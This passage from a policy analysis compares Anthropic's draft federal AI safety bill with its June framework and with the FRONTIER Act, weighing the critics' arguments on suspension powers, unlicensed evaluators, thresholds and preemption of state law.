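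- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.

The possible remedies included fines for releasing models with poorly controlled risks. Such fines would let the government penalize a developer for inadequate precautions before any harm occurred, a power Anthropic had asked California to give up two years earlier. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which introduced the framework, explained that AI was advancing so fast that transparency alone was no longer enough. It called for government authority to block models "beyond what exists in current law or in existing proposals in Congress".

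Anthropic hedged these proposals, however. It called the four cases and the remedies "possible approaches" and wrote that legislators could start with a lighter approach. It also offered several safeguards against abuse, such as requiring the agency to go to court or allowing it to act only on the listed violations. The test for preemption refers to the *strongest* measures in the framework, and the October draft doesn't include them, though a defender could say that the draft chooses from the options Anthropic offered.

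### The FRONTIER Act

Critics mostly compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party. It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft they had released in June. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the June draft would have put a three-year freeze on state laws governing how companies build AI. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, objected in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that it replaced a state floor with a federal ceiling.

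The FRONTIER Act as introduced also limited what states could require. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that states could not impose new substantive duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, and names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the laws the clause targeted. In exchange, the bill included much more federal regulation than Anthropic's draft.

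The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. The largest developers would have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization", with access to their records at any time, to judge whether their precautions were adequate. The bill defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard is loose, since an optimistic developer can claim enormous benefits, but the state laws then in force set no standard for adequacy.

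The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk without prior court approval. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days and require a written finding, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new written finding. The developer could demand a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

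| Provision | Anthropic's framework, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can halt a model | An agency, directly or through a court | Secretary of Commerce; courts review the order afterwards | Federal judge, if Commerce asks |
| Grounds for a halt | Missing or flawed evaluation, or a significant risk of catastrophe | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent catastrophic risk from one of three causes |
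| Outside evaluators | Standards, with licensing as an option | Licensed by Commerce | Registered with Commerce; no licence |
| New federal standards | Agency could write rules, within limits | Minimum requirements for frameworks and evaluators | No power to set standards for evaluators or safe models |
| Loss of control that must be reported | Only if it kills or injures someone | Any | A model that breaks containment and gets into outside systems |
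| State laws | Override only for a federal law as strong as the framework | No new state duties on transparency, audits or incidents | Overrides state rules on the same matters, and state orders to suspend a model |

### Whether the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop

The most serious objection came from Nathan Calvin of Encode, who thought passing the draft would leave people less protected against catastrophes than existing law does. Mowshowitz reprinted his objection alongside others. Calvin gave two reasons, one about the states and one about the federal court.

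One provision of the draft seems meant to stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that "suspend the development, deployment, or internal use of an AI model" to prevent an imminent catastrophe. State courts can ordinarily order defendants in any industry to stop doing dangerous things. By October, eight states suing OpenAI had asked for an order barring further testing of advanced models until the company had adequate safeguards. Nobody knows whether a court would grant one, but if Calvin reads the provision correctly, the draft could take that remedy away from states before any court had ruled.

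In federal court, Commerce would have to explain in detail why no alternative to halting the model would prevent the catastrophe. Hashim noted in Transformer's editorial of 19 October that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how the order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin complained that the draft listed no considerations supporting the order.

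He overstates this last point a little. A judge would reach the question of harm to the developer only in a case about an imminent catastrophe, so the court would already be considering the reason for halting the model. How much the balancing matters depends on the size of the danger. Suppose a suspension costs a developer and its customers $5 billion. If the model threatens $1 billion in damage, just enough to meet the threshold, the suspension does more harm than good even if the disaster is certain. If it threatens $1 trillion, the suspension is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than half a percentage point. A judge who gave the developer's certain losses the same attention in both cases would get the second one badly wrong.

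Cimino replied that Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace or chemical hazards, and that the power to halt a model was substantial enough to need safeguards against abuse. He agreed that the bar for using the power shouldn't be so high that nobody ever used it. Mowshowitz objected that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI may be irreversible. He also pointed out that even in workplace cases the government can get a temporary order without notifying the other side beforehand. He wanted the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards.

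Anthropic's own framework had suggested something close to this. Under it, an agency might impose temporary remedies in cases of imminent catastrophic risk, and these would lapse if a court didn't uphold them. This would protect a developer from a long suspension without leaving the model running while lawyers prepared their case. According to its critics, the October draft puts the court's decision before any remedy.

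The rule that only Commerce may act, which several reports singled out, is a poor reason to prefer the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act also makes its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, although that procedure is much easier to use.

Calvin's claim looks right about state powers for the leaked text. It is less certain about federal powers, because Cimino said the draft would not replace the government's national security authorities or export controls. Either way, the draft is hard to reconcile with the company's promise in June of blocking powers that went beyond current law and existing bills.

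### Evaluators without licences

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI was kinder, calling the draft a "pretty reasonable AI safety bill" and giving Anthropic some credit for proposing one when other frontier developers had not. He also preferred some of its provisions to the FRONTIER Act's. The draft made clear that evaluators would work with a developer continuously, and it gave them better access to information. But he thought the access clause might violate the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches.

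Even so, he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. He later also criticized its lack of licensing for evaluators. He argued that evaluators with no licence to lose would compete to offer developers "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". He thought Anthropic might trust itself to choose a demanding evaluator, but doubted that it trusted its competitors to do so.

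The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both allow a developer to pay the auditor who checks its compliance. The main difference is that the FRONTIER Act relies on the threat of losing a licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verification organization's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protections, unless the organization had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. An organization with several clients would risk its whole business by being lenient towards one. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators can certify themselves, according to Hashim, and a lenient one may attract more work.

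Anthropic knew about the problem. In its framework, it had warned of "evaluator shopping" and suggested that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers. It had also suggested exploring licences. Cimino wrote in October that the company was still considering the options and would soon propose requirements for evaluators, based on its own experience with them. That is a fair reason for leaving a detailed scheme out of an early text, but a weaker one for writing a bill that would override state rules on outside evaluation before the federal replacement was ready.

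### Thresholds, updates and the test Anthropic set itself

Several critics thought the threshold for halting a model was too high. Mother Jones noted that a model likely to kill only a few people would fall below it, and that the list of risks left out AI-powered fraud. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) observed that none of the incidents AI companies had recently disclosed came near $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

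Cimino answered that the threshold came directly from California law but conceded that it was probably time to reconsider it. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures, so anyone who prefers that bill can't object much to the numbers themselves. But SB 53 uses them to define the risks that developers must plan for and report on, while the draft makes them part of what Commerce must prove in court, along with imminence. It is harder to prove that a disaster of that size is about to happen than to plan for a remote one.

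Mowshowitz went further and argued that an attack like the one on Hugging Face would trigger nothing in the draft unless it caused 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This seems wrong about reporting. Cimino said that the draft required developers to report a model that broke containment and gained access to outside systems, which describes that attack well. The draft is stricter on this point than SB 53 and Anthropic's framework. A court could also halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model, which Mowshowitz acknowledged was a big improvement.

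Alex Bores, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, asked how anyone could watch the summer's incidents and conclude that a bill from June was sufficient. He also argued that the draft was weaker than Anthropic's framework, and in places weaker than state law, for example on reporting deadlines and the types of risk it covered. He concluded that, by Anthropic's standard, the draft should not have overridden any state law.

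The documents support him. The June document would have let an agency act if a developer's evaluation was missing, its evaluator was unqualified, or there was a finding of *significant* risk. The October document required an imminent risk. Cimino's best reply is that the draft was early and left out some of what Anthropic wanted. But when Politico first asked about the draft, an Anthropic spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

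The draft would also be hard to improve once it became law. Hashim pointed out that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, and that with state laws overridden, only Congress could strengthen the rules. In 2024 Amodei had told Newsom that more prescriptive rules might make sense within two or three years, but the draft gives no agency the power to write them.

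Cimino defended the idea of preemption by comparing it with the Atomic Energy Act and the federal rules for high-risk medical devices. A company needs a federal licence before it can run a nuclear reactor, and generally needs federal approval before it can sell a high-risk device. Congress limited the states' role in return for these checks, which happen before anyone is exposed to the danger, but Anthropic's draft does not include such checks.

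Hashim reported that Cimino conceded the wording of Anthropic's preemption clause was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it. Cimino wanted to make clear that states kept an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating "a lab's capacity to shut down a model". This revision might not meet Calvin's objection, because a state law requiring developers to be *able* to shut down a model is different from a state court order to shut one down.

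### Commercial interest or fear of the president

Mowshowitz thought the draft showed that Anthropic was more afraid of the government enforcing rules against it than worried about whether the government could enforce them against everyone. His description could fit a company that wants to avoid costs or one that fears officials would use safety powers to punish it.

The Pentagon ban and the forced suspension of its models earlier in 2026 gave Anthropic good reason for this fear. According to Settra (2026), in *The Framework Podcast*, the Commerce Department let Mythos 5 return on 26 June for a vetted group of American infrastructure companies but kept Fable 5, the consumer model, offline. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same department could have suspended a model for weeks before any judge reviewed the decision. Kelsey Piper, a journalist who covers AI, concluded that Anthropic was terrified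 of an executive branch that could make it stop "at the drop of a hat". Hashim also saw the draft as the work of a company targeted by a capricious government.

Fear of the president explains some of the draft, including the judge in Washington, the lack of deference to Commerce and perhaps the lack of rulemaking. But it doesn't explain why states should lose the power to suspend a model, since state courts and attorneys general don't work for the president. Commercial interest or a sincere wish for one consistent rule explains removing that power more easily. Someone who distrusted the administration would have a reason to keep state powers in case Commerce failed to act against a favoured company.

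The draft also seems to give Anthropic less protection than its fear calls for. The June suspension relied on export controls, which Cimino said the draft would leave in place. If he is right, the administration could impose another suspension even after the bill became law.

Anthropic's dislike of official discretion predates Trump's return to office. In 2024, Amodei objected to California's power to seek injunctions before harm occurred. The same view appears in both episodes, which suggests a settled belief, a settled interest or both. The events of 2026 probably strengthened that view.

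David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, made nearly the opposite complaint in October 2025. He accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, saying it was frightening people in order to win regulations that would hurt start-ups. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that SB 53 exempted smaller companies from its main duties. Sacks thought self-interest led Anthropic to demand too much regulation, while its safety critics think self-interest leads it to demand too little. Because self-interest can explain either position, it isn't much help in predicting what position Anthropic will take next.

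Judging by its record elsewhere, Anthropic doesn't seem to be trying to escape regulation. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed Illinois's SB 315, according to Transformer. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic joined Encode and the Secure AI Project in supporting a Massachusetts bill, while OpenAI objected to the bill's AI provisions and preferred a requirement like Illinois's. Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First went to a campaign against Leading the Future, which planned to spend $125 million on candidates who favour lighter regulation, according to Bloomberg Government.

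These positions are at least inconvenient for a company that simply wants fewer rules. They also make the October draft harder to understand, because it would override the audit requirement in SB 315 only months after Anthropic endorsed it. One reading is that Anthropic readily accepts disclosure and audits but resists giving any official the power to stop its work. That reading fits the 2024 letters, the state endorsements and the draft, but it fits the June framework less well. It is also compatible with sincere concern about safety and abuse of power, and with a commercial interest in keeping models on the market.

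### After the election

Mowshowitz objected to the timing as much as to the contents. He had warned that opponents of regulation would use the last weeks of the Republican Congress to override state laws in exchange for some transparency, and he was angry to find Anthropic circulating a bill of that kind. Cimino gives a more innocent explanation, that Anthropic had been promoting its framework for months and congressional offices wanted to see it written as legislation.

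*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites sources who said that a Senate bill from Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune was the only one with a chance before 2027. Newsquawk (2026) relayed a report by the congressional news outlet Punchbowl that disagreements with Anthropic had put an agreement among the three senators on hold. This suggests the company has influence in Washington. The report did not describe the disagreements, so Anthropic might have been holding out for stronger rules, weaker ones or narrower preemption.

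The November election then changed what was possible in Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the incoming Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world’s congressional pick* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener will be among the new House members.

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that sets a minimum standard instead of a maximum, so that stricter state laws would survive. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast noted that she had not released the full text. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

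Her rewrite weakens Cimino's argument that a federal law needs a ceiling to attract votes, but doesn't refute it. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would have to persuade at least four Republicans. They would also fall well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto. So some of the members Cimino had in mind may still hold the deciding votes, though they will be negotiating with a stronger opponent than they faced in October.

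No revised version of Anthropic's bill had become public by the end of November. Amodei's five principles for legislation, which appeared on November 30, don't specify what the preemption clause should say. Trahan's rewrite includes a specific clause, and it protects state law more than the framework Anthropic published in June, which allowed federal law to override stricter state laws if the federal rules were strong enough.
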